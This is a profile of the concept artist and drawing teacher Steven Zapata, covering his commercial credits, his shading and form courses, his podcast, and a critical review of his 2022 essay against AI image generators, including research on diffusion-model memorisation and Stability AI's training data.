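# Steven Zapata: concept artist, drawing teacher and critic of AI image generators

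## Training and commercial work as a concept artist

Steven Zapata is an American concept artist, illustrator and drawing teacher. Outside the art world, he is probably best known for opposing image generators, AI models such as Stable Diffusion and Midjourney that produce pictures from written descriptions. He published a video essay against them in October 2022, and a year later he spoke at a roundtable held by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that polices unfair competition and deceptive business practices. By then he had worked in commercial art and teaching for about twelve years.

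### From brief to approved design

Concept art is the drawings and paintings that settle how a character, place or object will look before anyone builds the game, film or attraction. Paul Scott Canavan, an art director interviewed in Creative Bloq's *What is concept art?*, calls the attractive paintings on loading screens key art and places them somewhere between concept art and illustration. He says early concept work is often ugly. Artists paste it together from photographs and bits of other projects, and they seldom put it in a portfolio.

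On a game, the artist may be told little more than whether the world should look stylised or realistic. The artist does research, then quickly makes loose pictures, many of which the director discards. The remaining ideas become more specific over rounds of comments. A drawing takes far less work to change than a 3D model, so this is the time to find mistakes, though some slip through. Ibrahim Idris, a concept artist on *Tales of Kenzera: Zau*, gave the game's hero a long scarf. During production the animation lead told him to cut it above the knee because it deformed badly in 3D.

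Once the look is settled, the artist draws model sheets, technical drawings that a 3D artist can use to sculpt a face or a prop. Studios send much of this sculpting to outside firms, so the sheet has to make sense to someone who has never spoken to the concept artist and may speak another language. Late in production, the artist may also paint over screenshots of the unfinished game to show the 3D team what to refine. Game locations also have to work for play. Maxime Desmettre, who worked on *Eternal Strands*, told Creative Bloq that he thinks about how much room enemies need for a fight and about landmarks that keep the player from getting lost.

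Concept artists on films start from a script. Stobie (2025), in *ILM Evolutions*, interviewed artists at Industrial Light & Magic, the visual effects company founded for *Star Wars*. David Nakabayashi, who runs its art department, explained that concept artists depict the key moments of the story to show everyone what the film will look like before anyone knows. Studios have used such pictures to help decide whether to make a film, and effects crews have used them to work out costs. For *Men in Black II*, Nakabayashi had to turn a trash can into a killer robot. He imagined it opening like a flower, with several gun turrets inside. After a few changes, the design went to the computer graphics team, and he kept developing it with the modellers, painters and animators.

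Audiences walk into a theme park design, so Qianjiao Ma, a concept artist quoted in *Theme park design* (Neale, 2019), has to think about the entire space, including ceiling heights and furniture sizes, whereas a film artist can concentrate on a single shot. When Stephan Martinière worked on a Pirates of the Caribbean boat ride, the client gave him a rough 3D model of each room, blueprints and references from the film. He then met the creative directors to discuss the story, safety, lighting and how much clearance the boats needed. He started the paintings after those discussions and refined them for months because they were to be the main visual guide for the rest of the project. *Designing concept art for theme park attractions* (Vernet, 2020) gives the simpler example of a magic carpet ride, where the carpet must look right and also stop guests from falling off.

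The schedules differ too. An artist at Industrial Light & Magic may spend only one day on a production, although one artist Stobie interviewed spent two years on *The Marvels*. Martinière says Warner Bros. World in Abu Dhabi, a park Zapata also worked on, took ten years from the first concept art to completion.

### Who owns the drawings

Concept artists usually do all this as work for hire, under a contract that gives the client the rights to what the artist makes. IAPP's *Notes from the FTC's Creative Economy and Generative AI roundtable* (2023), a summary from an association of privacy professionals, explains that the hiring party owns the copyright unless the contract specifies otherwise. A digital designer, a screenwriter and a voice actor told the roundtable that they do not own most of what they produce.

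Suppose a studio pays an artist a fee to design a monster. The studio holds the copyright, so the artist can't license the monster to someone else afterwards. If a company wants to add the picture to a training set, the collection of captioned images from which an image generator learns, the studio could agree or refuse without asking him.

Concept artists own the copyright in the pictures they make for themselves, but not in much of their paid work. This complicates the demand, which Zapata later made, that AI companies ask artists before using their work. A rule that protects copyright owners could leave the person who did the drawing with no say and no payment. Zapata's 2022 essay does not address this problem.

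### ArtCenter and New York

Zapata studied Entertainment Design at ArtCenter College of Design, in the Los Angeles area. The department, which opened in the 2000s according to ArtCenter, prepares students for the kind of work described above. In an interview with Muddy Colors, an illustration blog, he remembered design school as "a little hard-nosed". He said nobody there taught him to look at his own state of mind while drawing, and he thought students learned that from one another or from the occasional teacher who dared to bring it up. In those years he had the conventional ambition of becoming a popular and successful designer for films, which he called "the main orienting force" of the formative part of his career.

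Few firm dates are available for Zapata's commercial work. The biography that the FTC (2023) posted for its roundtable credits him with 12 years of experience in "commercial design, illustration, and art education", which suggests he started in about 2011. That count includes teaching, so it can't be used to date his first studio job. Zapata gives 13 years in *Form From Imagination*, the page for his online drawing course. LightBox Expo, a convention for entertainment artists, gives the same figure in its undated biography, *Steven Zapata*. The 13-year figure also fits a start in 2011 if he wrote the text in 2024.

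He had moved to New York by 2019. In LightBox Expo's *Steven Zapata* (2019), he says he has made concept and production art for video games, film, print, advertising and theme parks. He began a two-year teaching post at ArtCenter the same year.

### The credits

Almost everything on record about Zapata's commercial work comes from him. His website lists clients and projects without roles or dates. The FTC biography is more specific, but LightBox Expo's *Steven Zapata* (2023) has the same wording for a convention later that month, so he very probably supplied the text to both. FTC staff later mentioned that the roundtable's speakers included artists who had contributed to The Elder Scrolls, but they may have taken this from the biography. There is no particular reason to doubt the credits, though we learn much more from them about where he worked than about what he drew.

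His best-documented games work is for *The Elder Scrolls Online*, an online multiplayer fantasy role-playing game. He lists three releases, Summerset, Murkmire and Elsweyr, which came out in 2018 and 2019. UESP, a fan-run encyclopedia of the series, classes Summerset and Elsweyr as "chapters", the game's large expansions, and Murkmire as a smaller downloadable addition. The biography says only that he "contributed" to the game, so the nature and extent of his work are unclear. His client list also includes Lionsgate Games and the developer Allods Team.

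For tabletop games, he names Paizo's *Pathfinder*, a fantasy role-playing game, and Petersen Games' *Cthulhu Mythos* line, which draws on the horror writer H. P. Lovecraft's monsters. He doesn't specify whether these jobs were concept art, and some may have been finished illustrations, since tabletop publishers print pictures in their books and on their boxes.

The only film named is *Noelle*, Disney's 2019 Christmas comedy, and the word used for Zapata's work on it is again "contributed". The website lists Warner Brothers, MGM, Lionsgate, Universal, Nickelodeon, DC and National Geographic without naming any projects. Some of that work may not have been concept art, since Zapata includes storyboarding among his fields. A storyboard plans the action of a scene shot by shot, while concept art establishes how the things in it look.

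With theme parks and exhibitions the biography has a stronger verb. Zapata "designed" attractions, it reads, including three large ones:

- Warner Bros. World, the park in Abu Dhabi, which opened in 2018
- the USA Pavilion for World Expo 2020 in Dubai, an event that the pandemic pushed back to October 2021
- the Harry Potter studio tour in London

Zapata would have worked on all of these with other artists. Martinière also lists the Abu Dhabi park among his credits, and a ten-year project employs a lot of artists. Zapata's client list also includes Thinkwell Group, which designs attractions. He may have done some of this work through the company, though he doesn't say so.

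In *Form From Imagination*, Zapata lists his specialities as design, anatomy, figure drawing, scene composition and "rapid ideation sketching". This list is the best hint about his role in commercial projects. Rapid ideation is the early, loose stage of a project, when the artist quickly shows a director many possibilities. If that was a large part of his job, it would help explain why there are so few known examples of his commercial work, since clients throw many of these sketches away and the public rarely sees the rest.

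### Software and pencil

In his 2022 essay *The End of Art*, Zapata says he was making pictures in MS Paint before he was 10. At 11 he made his first 3D images in Bryce 3D, a program best known for landscapes. He took up Photoshop at 13, and at 15 he made his first animations in Maya, which professional film and game studios use. He later learned the digital sculpting program ZBrush, along with Modo, SketchUp, Blender and others whose names he has forgotten. He owns a 3D printer, and he bought a virtual-reality headset to sculpt in the air.

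He gave this history to rebut the charge that critics of image generators are Luddites, so he had a reason to make it long, but it is believable because his trade demanded most of it. Nakabayashi recalled that artists at Industrial Light & Magic still drew with pencils and markers until *Pirates of the Caribbean* in 2003, when the director, Gore Verbinski, told them not to give him a pencil sketch because he wanted to see how the cursed pirates would look in his film. One of the artists, Aaron McBride, scanned turkey jerky and laid the texture over a plastic skull. Stobie reports that from then on, clients expected concept art to look like a photograph. Artists later turned to 3D software to make such images faster. Neale says that theme park clients often give the artist a rough model made in SketchUp, one of the programs on Zapata's list. Someone who entered the business around 2011 and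 refused to use a computer would have had trouble finding work.

Zapata mostly uses pencil for his personal work. In Proko's *Drawing and Shading Complex Forms from Imagination*, a demonstration with 410,000 views, he draws a harpy from Dante's *Inferno* in graphite, without a model or photograph, from the first loose gesture to detailed texture. His profile on the same art-teaching site, Proko's *Steven Zapata*, lists ordinary materials: smooth Bristol paper in 18 by 24 inch sheets, mechanical pencils with HB lead, some black coloured pencils, a few erasers and "store-brand cheap blending stumps", which are paper sticks for smudging graphite. When a student who worked digitally asked whether the shading lessons would carry over, Zapata answered that he uses the same concepts in his own digital work.

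Zapata treats pencil and computer as compatible, and the more important difference may be who a drawing is for. A commercial design has to meet a brief and satisfy a director. He won't explain what his pencil drawings mean, because he regards his own reading as just one more interpretation. He told Muddy Colors that he counts a drawing as a success if he made it in a state of peace and openness, "no matter what it looks like", a standard that wouldn't be enough for a paying client.

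In the same interview, he said that this way of working had eroded his interest in industry success, and that his old wish to become a well-known film designer had vanished at about the age when he would have expected it to peak. He attributed the change to the pleasure of drawing and didn't mention image generators in connection with it. He said he would recommend the experience to most people. The interview is undated, but he was playing Sabrina Carpenter's "Please Please Please" on a loop at the time, which puts it in the summer of 2024 or later.

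## Teaching drawing in the classroom and online

Zapata returned to ArtCenter in 2019 and taught in the Concept track of its Entertainment Design department until 2021. ArtCenter says the track combines illustration and industrial design, and that students train in drawing, rendering, model building, sculpting and 3D software. Zapata taught design and storytelling there, according to the biography LightBox Expo printed in 2023. In a later version he adds foundational drawing and painting, but he lists his ArtCenter and online classes together, so he may have taught those two subjects only online. He lived in New York and probably taught some of his ArtCenter classes remotely, since the pandemic closed American campuses in March 2020.

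Zapata doesn't think college suits everything he wants to teach. He told Muddy Colors that "observing the mind" is too slippery a subject for most classes and grading systems. He was also unhappy with the art videos on YouTube, which all seemed to be pure entertainment or tutorials on "the same 10 things". The artists he knew were introspective, but that side of them never came up online. He made his more meditative videos partly out of that frustration, and he says they have given him deeper connections with people than anything he has taught about technique.

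### The channel and the podcast

On his YouTube channel, Zapata talks about art while viewers watch a drawing take shape. He used to draw in cafés, but he now records most of what he draws and isn't comfortable setting up lights and tripods next to a café table. For the 2022 essay against image generators, he drew "Prey For A Spiritual Creature", a large pencil piece done from imagination "for the sheer love of drawing". The channel had more than 120,000 subscribers when Zapata wrote the text for his largest course, probably around 2024.

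He also releases the audio from his videos as the *Steven Zapata Art Podcast*, which has 23 episodes dated 2019 to 2024, and he sends listeners to YouTube to see the art. Some of the recordings were already old when he added them, such as "What is Drawing?", the channel's first video, which became a podcast episode in September 2022. He begins that 14-minute talk by wondering why people subscribed to his channel when it had no videos. In his notes, Zapata writes that everyone knows a drawing when they see one, so he proposes to get "needlessly philosophical" about what a drawing is.

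Zapata's "How To Get In The Zone" is a 24-minute guided drawing exercise. He asks listeners to fetch a pencil and a sheet of paper and draw along with him so that they can experience flow, the state of being so absorbed in an activity that self-consciousness drops away. He calls the recording one of his favourite things he has ever done.

Judging by their titles, many of the other talks are about an artist's habits and morale: "Overcoming The Sad Middle Of A Drawing", "Don't Let Social Media Determine Your Art Diet" and "You Should Be Excited To Draw". Another is about why it's important to "get good" at drawing.

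By 2024 the talks had become longer and odder. Zapata released an experimental one and asked his audience whether such talks belonged on his main channel. He thought they didn't, so he kept the rest for paying supporters on Patreon, in a collection called "The Deep End". Listeners encouraged him, and he released more of them publicly. "Philosophy of Life Drawing", from June 2024, lasts an hour and is about drawing from a live model. Zapata introduces it with a verse by Śāntideva, an eighth-century Buddhist monk, who compares the human body to a boat that will be hard to find again. The verse ends, "The time that you have now, you fool, is not for sleep!" A month later Zapata released "The Mystery of Color", which he introduces with "Color is fascinating! And also, isn't real." It is also about an hour long.

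### Shading as drawing on the inside

Zapata sells three courses on Proko. The best known, *Secrets of Shading*, is about light and has 10 lessons lasting almost five hours in total. In it, he presents shading as "drawing on the inside" of a form. An outline shows where an object stops. To shade the area within it, the artist has to imagine a solid surface and work out which parts turn towards the light.

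According to the chapter list on Zapata's own sales page, the course starts with a plain sphere. He compares a point of light with a soft source, then stretches the sphere into lozenges and bends it into irregular organic shapes. He then demonstrates on two tentacles, two arms and a full figure. Tentacles are good practice for arms because they have no flat sides or corners to show where the light ends. One student, Gordon Tran, had been building arms out of boxes and cylinders, one at a time, and wrote that he nearly cried when Zapata showed him how to draw arms without them. Proko uses the comment to sell the course, but it is specific about what Tran learned.

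Proko counted 192,000 views for the course in March 2026, but that figure overstates how many people took it. The site's list of lessons shows 162,000 views for "Shading from Imagination", presumably the course's one free lesson, and 5,900 for the opening lesson on the sphere. The number of people who have paid for Zapata's shading course on Proko is therefore probably in the thousands. Others have bought it directly from him.

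### Six months from sphere to colour

His biggest course, *Form From Imagination*, has 61 lessons and lasts nearly 13 hours. It aims for a state Zapata calls being "on the form", in which the artist feels as if the pencil were sculpting a real object on the page. He thinks this helps even people who work from a model or a photograph, because they still have to understand the solid object they are drawing.

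The first of the 28 assignments in the *Form From Imagination Assignment Book* is to draw a ball lit from the front and slightly to one side. The student has to include all 12 "modeling factors", Zapata's term for the optical effects that make a flat drawing look solid, and should spend over an hour on the drawing. Zapata says a good drawing of a simple sphere still takes him "a solid hour". He thinks people who learn online often have no idea how slow drawing is, because they have never had the chance to "silently loiter around a professional artist".

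Next the student lights the ball from behind, so that most of it is dark. Zapata wants students to learn that a drawing can hide much of its subject and still be good. With the cube, he introduces what he calls a 1-2-3 read, in which the three visible faces each get a clearly different tone, with face 1 the lightest. If the top is the lightest face, the light must be high, so the cube should cast a short shadow to match the shading.

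The student later draws a block with chimneys and cutouts, where one part casts a shadow on another. To work out where the shadows fall, the student makes an extra drawing of the block from the lamp's position. Any surface hidden from that viewpoint gets no direct light. Another drawing shows the back of the block, which the viewer will never see.

Zapata introduces invention early. In the seventh assignment students still draw a sphere, but they can turn it into a robot, a monster's head or a "flesh ball" as long as the shading keeps it round. The learning objectives for one still life are to experience fun, feel joy and "Understand happiness in a cold, clinical capacity." Students start heads as simplified blocks, which they trace or draw over photographs of familiar people and then use as the base for portraits. Later they draw four characters from a television show entirely from memory,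 without worrying about likeness.

Zapata lets objects have white, grey and black areas of their own only towards the end. This is harder because the artist has to decide how a white patch in shadow compares with a black patch in light. The 27th assignment introduces colour, on another sphere. The last assignment is to spend the rest of your life drawing things that make you go "Woah, hell yes!"

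Students who work digitally do more drawings in less time, for instance three spheres at no more than 15 minutes each. Zapata considers six months reasonable for the whole course and three months the minimum. He tells students to spend no more than half of their drawing time on his exercises, warning that it is easy to fill the day with tasks someone else has set and so avoid the hard work of having ideas. This advice is unusual from someone selling a $240 course, and it connects his technical teaching with his YouTube talks more than any of the shading lessons do.

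A module near the end of the course covers designing forms as well as shading them. In his note for one lesson, *Form And Void*, Zapata writes, "Form always implies space, and the best designers design both." Another lesson is about the terminator, the line where the lit part of an object meets its shadow. Redrawing that line makes the surface seem to change shape.

Proko's *Drawing Exercises for Beginners* is shorter, with six lessons in about three and a half hours. Zapata chose the exercises from hundreds he had tried over the years, and he does most of them in real time while talking. Tran, who also reviewed this course, describes one exercise with the box man, a figure made of simple boxes. He writes that the exercise is common, but that Zapata shows how to use the figure in larger and more complicated scenes. In another, students learn to judge scale and perspective in an imagined world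 without constantly resorting to technical construction.

### The harpy, from gesture to feathers

Zapata's free harpy demonstration combines many of these skills. Dante's harpies, which nest in the wood of the suicides in the *Inferno*, have human necks and faces, broad wings, clawed feet and feathered bellies. No model can pose as one, so the artist has to invent a body in which the human and bird parts look as if they belong to one animal.

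As Proko outlines the lesson, Zapata goes through his materials and then establishes the gesture, the first loose drawing of the pose and its movement, when he can still change almost anything easily. He then moves from sketching to rendering, using light and shadow to give the figure bulk. Next he develops the forms unique to this creature, and finally he adds intricate textures.

It makes sense to leave feathers until the end because detail is slow to draw and can't fix a body that doesn't look solid. Zapata's students practise the same thing on a smaller scale when they cover a sphere with heavy texture. The texture must break up the outline and catch highlights while the whole object still looks round.

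He has also drawn live while answering viewers' questions. In *Creature Design with Steven Zapata (LIVESTREAM)*, from about 2021, he sketched a creature from imagination while "letting form drive the design", which means starting with shapes and seeing what animal they suggest. Viewers asked him how to get a job at Disney, how to stop abandoning drawings at the sketch stage, and whether oblivion scared him. The stream had 175,000 views by March 2026. Another, *Sketching for Ukraine with Steven Zapata (LIVESTREAM)*, lasted a couple of hours and was for the #ArtistsHelpUkraine fundraiser.

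### Why draw at all

Zapata's main answer, in his conversation with Muddy Colors, is that drawing is a joy, and that this is a better reason to draw than becoming the best. He contrasts this with a character he calls the art villain, who draws to prove their father wrong or to crush a rival they haven't seen since they were eight. Art villains may work hard and become extremely good, but then they meet somebody who does better with less knowledge, less practice and much less misery, which undermines everything they believe about how art works.

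A self-aware artist would respond by questioning those beliefs, but the villain decides that art is a science with a right way and a wrong way, and that their own way is right. Zapata mainly objects to their effect as teachers. They tell students that certain styles or processes are unacceptable, and some of those students stop drawing before they find out what is fun about it.

He says art villains are everywhere, but he bases this on the artists he has known. The description might also seem to fit Zapata himself, since his courses include quite a few instructions on the right way to shade a ball. He can reply that he never presents good shading as the purpose of art, and that he tells students to spend at least half their time on whatever they like. He doesn't deny that some people have exceptional talent. He says that if he could press a button to make a random artist a thousand times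 more talented, he would press it as often as he could.

Zapata thinks most people would choose renown over joy, then learn while pursuing it that joy matters more. He adds that you usually can't convince people of this until they have lived through it, which makes the claim hard to test. He also came to this view after establishing himself professionally, and an artist looking for a first job may reasonably care more about being noticed. Zapata does say that people outside the most talented 0.01% can have a fulfilling practice that also supports them.

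Zapata describes what practice does to a person largely in terms of the body. He thinks the body holds most of what an artist knows and does the actual drawing, yet artists talk as if thinking about art correctly would make them great. He also thinks art slips away from people who try to seize it. He recommends occasionally dropping critical thought and letting the nervous system work without obstruction, for its own sake, though he isn't sure it makes anyone draw better. In the 2022 essay, he claims more definitely that copying by hand improves the copyist's skill.

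The spiritual side of his teaching goes back at least to 2019, when he told LightBox Expo that he loved the mystical and the arcane, and loved drawing most because it was both. He likes to think his pencil drawings come from a place of peace and joy. As he draws them, he feels as if he were reaching into that place with a "phantom limb" and slowly pulling out something that mixes with our world and his own identity on the way.

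It is hard to tell how literally he means this. He says he doesn't know what reality is, or even what his own emotions are, so he won't treat his reading of a drawing as the correct one. He doesn't believe in free will. He says artists can't control what their work brings them and don't really control the work either. He finds this easy to accept but knows it distresses other people. Asked whether we are all doomed, he said "Absolutely" and quoted Cormac McCarthy's novel *Stella Maris*, but a few questions later he said he was optimistic about "just about everything".

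### Teaching in 2026

*Form From Imagination* is the most recent of Zapata's courses to attract viewers on Proko. He was already selling it on his own website when Muddy Colors published the conversation. It had only 558 views on Proko in March 2026 and about 1,900 by August, which suggests that Proko had added it not long before. He had 18,000 followers on Proko in March.

Zapata was on the programme of LightBox Expo in Pasadena in October 2026, for a panel titled "Show Me Something I've Never Seen Before". The panel listing uses his older biography, which credits him with 13 years of experience. The same schedule included the 2026 Concept Art Awards, and Animation Scoop gives the festival's dates as 23 to 25 October. ArtCenter's *LightBox Expo 2025* (2025) lists different panels for the college the year before, none of them with Zapata.

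Five years after he stopped teaching at ArtCenter, Zapata spoke at LightBox Expo on a panel that carried the college's name. The other speakers were Carlo Arellano, David James and Fernando Olmedo, whom the college had listed in 2025 as its associate chair of Concept Design. The expo advertised a discussion of how to make something new under the pressures of production, when millions of images are a click away, and of whether originality is a gift, a process or the result of endless attempts.

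## The October 2022 essay against image generators

Zapata posted "The End of Art: An Argument Against Image AIs" on YouTube on 17 October 2022, when image generators were still new to most artists. The music-business news site Music Ally (2022) reported that Stability AI, a London startup, had released Stable Diffusion to the public in August. According to a round-up by Abbey Road Red, the recording studio's technology arm, Meta unveiled a text-to-video system in September, Google followed less than a week later, and Stability AI raised $101 million in October.

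The essay lasts over 40 minutes. Zapata answers six common defences of image generators, then turns to a music model that he thinks exposes a double standard. He accuses his fellow artists of "bovine acquiescence" and says he can't ignore the shadow the technology is casting on "the minds of students". He has "no problem saying" that the generators' output "is art", and he is certain that some of it will move him deeply. He also admits that he is not a machine-learning expert and that part of the essay is fortune-telling.

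### Where the pictures came from

Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model, which is basically a program for removing noise from pictures. Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, explain how developers train one. The training software takes a picture x and mixes it with random noise ε:

x′ = √a · x + √(1 − a) · ε

The number a is between 0 and 1. At 1 the picture is untouched, and at 0 only noise remains. The model receives the noisy picture x′ and predicts the noise. The software measures the squared difference between the prediction and the real noise, then adjusts the model to reduce that difference. It does this for millions of pictures at many levels of noise. The model also receives each picture's caption, so it learns which words go with which shapes. To make a new picture, the software starts from pure noise and removes it in steps, guided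 by the user's description.

This takes an enormous number of captioned pictures, and Stability AI got them from LAION-5B, a list assembled by the German nonprofit LAION. To build it, Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (*LAION-5B*, 2022) searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for images with alt-text, the description that screen-reading software reads out to blind users. They downloaded the images with about 300 cheap rented computers, then used CLIP, an OpenAI model that scores how well a text matches a picture, to remove the poor matches. That removed about 90% of some 50 billion candidates and left 5.85 billion pairs, 2.32 billion with English captions.

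LAION published the web addresses and captions without the pictures. In *LAION-5B*, the group's announcement, Beaumont (2022) wrote that the "images are under their copyright" and recommended against using the list for finished industrial products. LAION also thanked Hugging Face, Doodlebot and Stability for computing power. According to Gulf News' *The future of AI relies on a high school teacher's free database*, LAION's founder Christoph Schuhmann teaches physics and computer science near Hamburg, and his team worked unpaid. Emad Mostaque, a former hedge fund manager, offered to cover their computing costs. They got access to machines that would normally have cost $9,000 or $10,000. Mostaque then launched Stability AI, trained Stable Diffusion on LAION's data and hired two of the group's researchers.

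### "The AI just collects references"

Zapata first responds to the claim that image generators gather references the way artists do. He leaves the question of how they learn for later and starts with law and money. He says that some countries give research nonprofits copyright exemptions, and that material collected by two such nonprofits, LAION and Common Crawl, ended up in the flagship product of a company seeking a billion-dollar valuation. He calls this data laundering, the phrase used in Andy Baio's September 2022 article *AI Data Laundering*, which Zapata links under the video.

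Zapata gets most of the facts right, but he says Common Crawl downloaded the images, when LAION did. He doesn't mention that LAION advised against commercial use, which would have strengthened his case. But $10,000 of computing for a group of volunteers doesn't look much like a corporate scheme to avoid liability, even if Mostaque benefited from it.

Zapata also says that an ordinary person would run a legal risk by pasting many of these pictures into a blog. This comparison is weaker, because a blog shows the picture to the public and training doesn't, unless the model later reproduces it. EFF, an American digital-rights group, argues that downloading images to analyse them and make new, noninfringing ones is "very likely to be fair use", the US exception that allows some copying without permission. If EFF is right, Stability AI didn't need a nonprofit's privileges in the US. That wouldn't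 answer Zapata's moral complaint that nobody asked the artists.

### A tool or a replacement

Zapata grants that generators may be tools for now, but he believes the companies intend to replace artists, and he cites their advertising as evidence. Stability AI's announcement promised "stunning art within seconds" and pointed to unretouched results. He searched the page for the word "artist" and found nothing. He says it would have been wrong to call each new wrench or rivet gun on a car assembly line a replacement for workers, but right to call the robotic arm one. He cites his experience with digital tools, from MS Paint to virtual reality, to show that he isn't a Luddite and can tell a tool from a replacement.

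Zapata's history shows that he likes new technology. The distinction between a tool and a replacement is unclear, since the robotic arm is a tool to the engineer who programs it. An art director who wants forty rough ideas for a monster could also call a generator a tool, while the concept artist who would have drawn them loses the job. Early concept work is probably the part of Zapata's trade most at risk from generators, because directors discard most of it and can tolerate mistakes.

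Zapata says the people who write prompts and choose the best pictures are training their own successor, because Midjourney publicly archives its images with the prompts and every choice a user makes is a record of taste. He is answering the usual reply that somebody still has to do this work. He was right that this material was publicly available. That same month, Wang, Montoya and colleagues (2022) released *DIFFUSIONDB*, a research dataset of prompts with 14 million Stable Diffusion images. Around the same time, vipermu released *Open Prompts*, with about 10 million images made from 2 million prompts on Stability AI's chat server. The suggested uses included training language models and finding the most common combinations of style words.

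### Stories in the Mega-Feed

Some artists hoped to retreat into comics, animation and games, where the story counts for more than any single picture. Zapata thinks machines will learn to tell stories as well. He predicts that they will soon stop needing prompts and will respond directly to news, sales figures and private conversations. In his scenario, people's phones will show them films about their own break-ups, or offer a thousand finished versions of a comic they had started researching. He calls this endless stream the "Mega-Feed".

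Zapata finds one argument for image generators compelling, that they would let everyone tell their story. But he says people also want it to matter that they told it, and in the Mega-Feed "not even your mother" will be able to find the story.

Later developments have supported his refusal to bet against the technology. In October 2022 Stability AI's music model could make only clips a few seconds long, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *AI Music Generators Could Be a Boon For Artists*. By August 2026 anyone could generate a complete song with vocals and lyrics using Suno or Udio, according to NPR's *The grueling fight over who profits from AI music* (2026). Meta launched a feed of synthetic video called Vibes in September 2025, and OpenAI launched another, the Sora app, days later.

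Automatic generation, without people writing prompts, has been slower to arrive. People typed the prompts for the videos on Vibes and Sora, and NPR describes Suno's users doing the same for songs. This may not last, since a company could have a language model write the prompts. Zapata's claim that human work would become invisible looks too strong so far. His own courses still drew viewers in 2026, but he had built his audience before AI-generated work became widespread, and a student starting now might have a much harder time.

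### Running it at home

Defenders of Stable Diffusion said that no company could take it away, because anyone could download it and run it offline. Zapata answers that the downloaded version will fall behind unless it is retrained on new data, which few people can afford, so most users would end up depending on what companies chose to offer. He suspects that the free period is bait. Once artists can no longer make a living, he says, the companies will take the generators away from the public and sell them to companies such as Google, Facebook and YouTube.

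AnonVagabond, by contrast, welcomed home versions because they make people less reliant on large corporations. Zapata underestimates what users can do with a finished model. They can fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on a small set of new pictures. Beaumont's announcement mentions that a volunteer, Clay Mullis, used part of LAION's data to fine-tune an OpenAI image model so that it could draw people again.

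Removing a picture is much harder than adding one, and Zapata's argument is stronger on this point. He points out that the released version of Stable Diffusion "will forever be out there", whatever Stability AI does with later ones. LAION now offers a revised list, Re-LAION-5B, with 5.5 billion pairs, but this doesn't change the models that people trained on the old list.

### Do people copy in the same way?

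The fifth defence, again about references, is that people copy too. Zapata first replies that even if this were true, it would be no reason to hand the work to a machine, because people enjoy making art and the machine gets nothing out of it.

He then denies that it is true. He says a person could hang a hundred Michelangelo drawings around their desk and still fail to draw like him, whereas a generator can reproduce "any effect it is sufficiently trained on". He adds that copying by hand improves the copyist, and that anyone who can copy Vermeer well has earned the ability. As a drawing teacher, he offers his own experience as evidence. The argument fits pencil work better than concept art, his old trade, in which artists often paste early designs together from photographs. Zapata excludes digital pasting from the kind of copying that improves people, but he doesn't say how much commercial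 art depends on it.

Researchers have since tested how often generators produce exact copies. Nasr and colleagues took the captions of the 350,000 most-duplicated pictures in Stable Diffusion's training set and generated 500 images from each caption, 175 million in all. When at least 10 of the 500 were nearly identical, they suspected memorisation and compared the result with the training pictures. The prompt "Ann Graham Lotz", for example, produced an almost perfect copy of the evangelist's Wikipedia photograph.

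The researchers found 109 near-copies. Most were of pictures that appeared at least 100 times in the training set, though the search was designed to look for duplicated pictures. Of the copies, 58% were photographs of a recognisable person, 17% were products for sale and 14% were logos or posters. About a dozen were other art or graphics. Google's larger Imagen model was worse, having memorised 23 of the 1,000 most-duplicated pictures and 3 of 500 unusual ones that appeared only once.

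The Stable Diffusion model is also too small to store a copy of every picture it was trained on. It takes up four gigabytes, as EFF notes, which is less than one byte for each of LAION's five billion pictures. Nasr and colleagues put the number of training images at 160 million, which would allow about 25 bytes each. These averages don't rule out the possibility that the model has stored a few pictures well.

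Somepalli, Singla and colleagues (2023) found in *Understanding and Mitigating Copying in Diffusion Models* that captions and duplication play similarly important roles in copying. *You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026) builds on evidence that particular "trigger" words set off the copying, and describes a way to steer the model away from a memorised picture during generation. *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings* (2026) traces memorisation to the numerical form in which the model receives the caption. *Rethinking Memorization Mitigation in Diffusion Models* (October 2026) proposes to reduce it by making the model follow the text more closely.

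*Filtering Memorization from Parameter-Space in Diffusion Models* (2026) collects two findings that matter more to a working artist. Models can copy part of a picture, which is harder to detect and prevent than copying all of it. Hobbyists often use small add-ons called LoRAs to teach a generator one character or one artist's style, and models memorise more when fine-tuned with larger LoRAs.

Zapata was right that generators can copy images exactly, and he said so three months before Nasr and colleagues published, but he was wrong to make such copying sound routine. An artist with a few pictures online has little reason to expect Stable Diffusion to reproduce one of them in full. Imitation of style is the more likely harm, and Nasr and colleagues deliberately left it out of their count.

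### The soul of the artist

Zapata rejects the comforting idea that a machine can't replace an artist's soul. He says our ideas are reactions to everything that has shaped us, and machines will soon be reacting to many of the same things. Most of what they make may be bland, but he expects there to be so much of it that some will be pictures you might have thought of yourself. This is an odd argument for an opponent of the technology, but it is consistent with his disbelief in free will. He also admits that some of the unedited output he had already seen made him stop in wonder.

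The commenter AnonVagabond drew comfort from this idea, writing that AI has no values, opinions or judgment, and that art is an expression of those things. That may well protect the pencil drawings Zapata makes for himself, but it helps a concept artist less, because the client is paying for a monster design that fits the brief.

### Dance Diffusion

The essay's best argument comes near the end and concerns music. Harmonai, a group within Stability AI, had just released a test version of Dance Diffusion, which generates short pieces of audio. Zapata reads out an article explaining that its makers used only copyright-free and volunteered recordings. According to the article, diffusion models are "prone to memorization and overfitting", so training one on copyrighted music could cause legal trouble, and Harmonai also wanted to honour artists' intellectual property. Stability AI told TechCrunch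 much the same thing that month, in a statement Music Ally reprinted: "The method here is opt-in only".

Stable Diffusion is also a diffusion model, so the same risk of memorisation applied to pictures. Yet Stability AI had trained it on pictures without asking the people who made them. Zapata tells his audience to replace "music" with "art" and see whether the policy still sounds reasonable. Then he asks them to imagine hearing both plans ten years earlier, one to use volunteered work and the other to vacuum up billions of images. He concludes that the company trampled visual artists because they were less likely to sue.

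A more innocent explanation for part of the difference is that Dance Diffusion was a small experiment. Weights & Biases' *A Gentle Introduction to Dance Diffusion* lists six models, each trained on a narrow collection, including one on piano recordings, two on Jonathan Mann's "Song A Day" project and one on the calls of Canada geese. Permission is much easier to get for collections like these than for the training data of a system that has to draw anything a user can describe. Stability AI might have been unable to build Stable Diffusion in 2022 from volunteered pictures alone. But that difficulty would only justify building something smaller, and it doesn't explain why the company spoke of honouring one group of artists and not the other.

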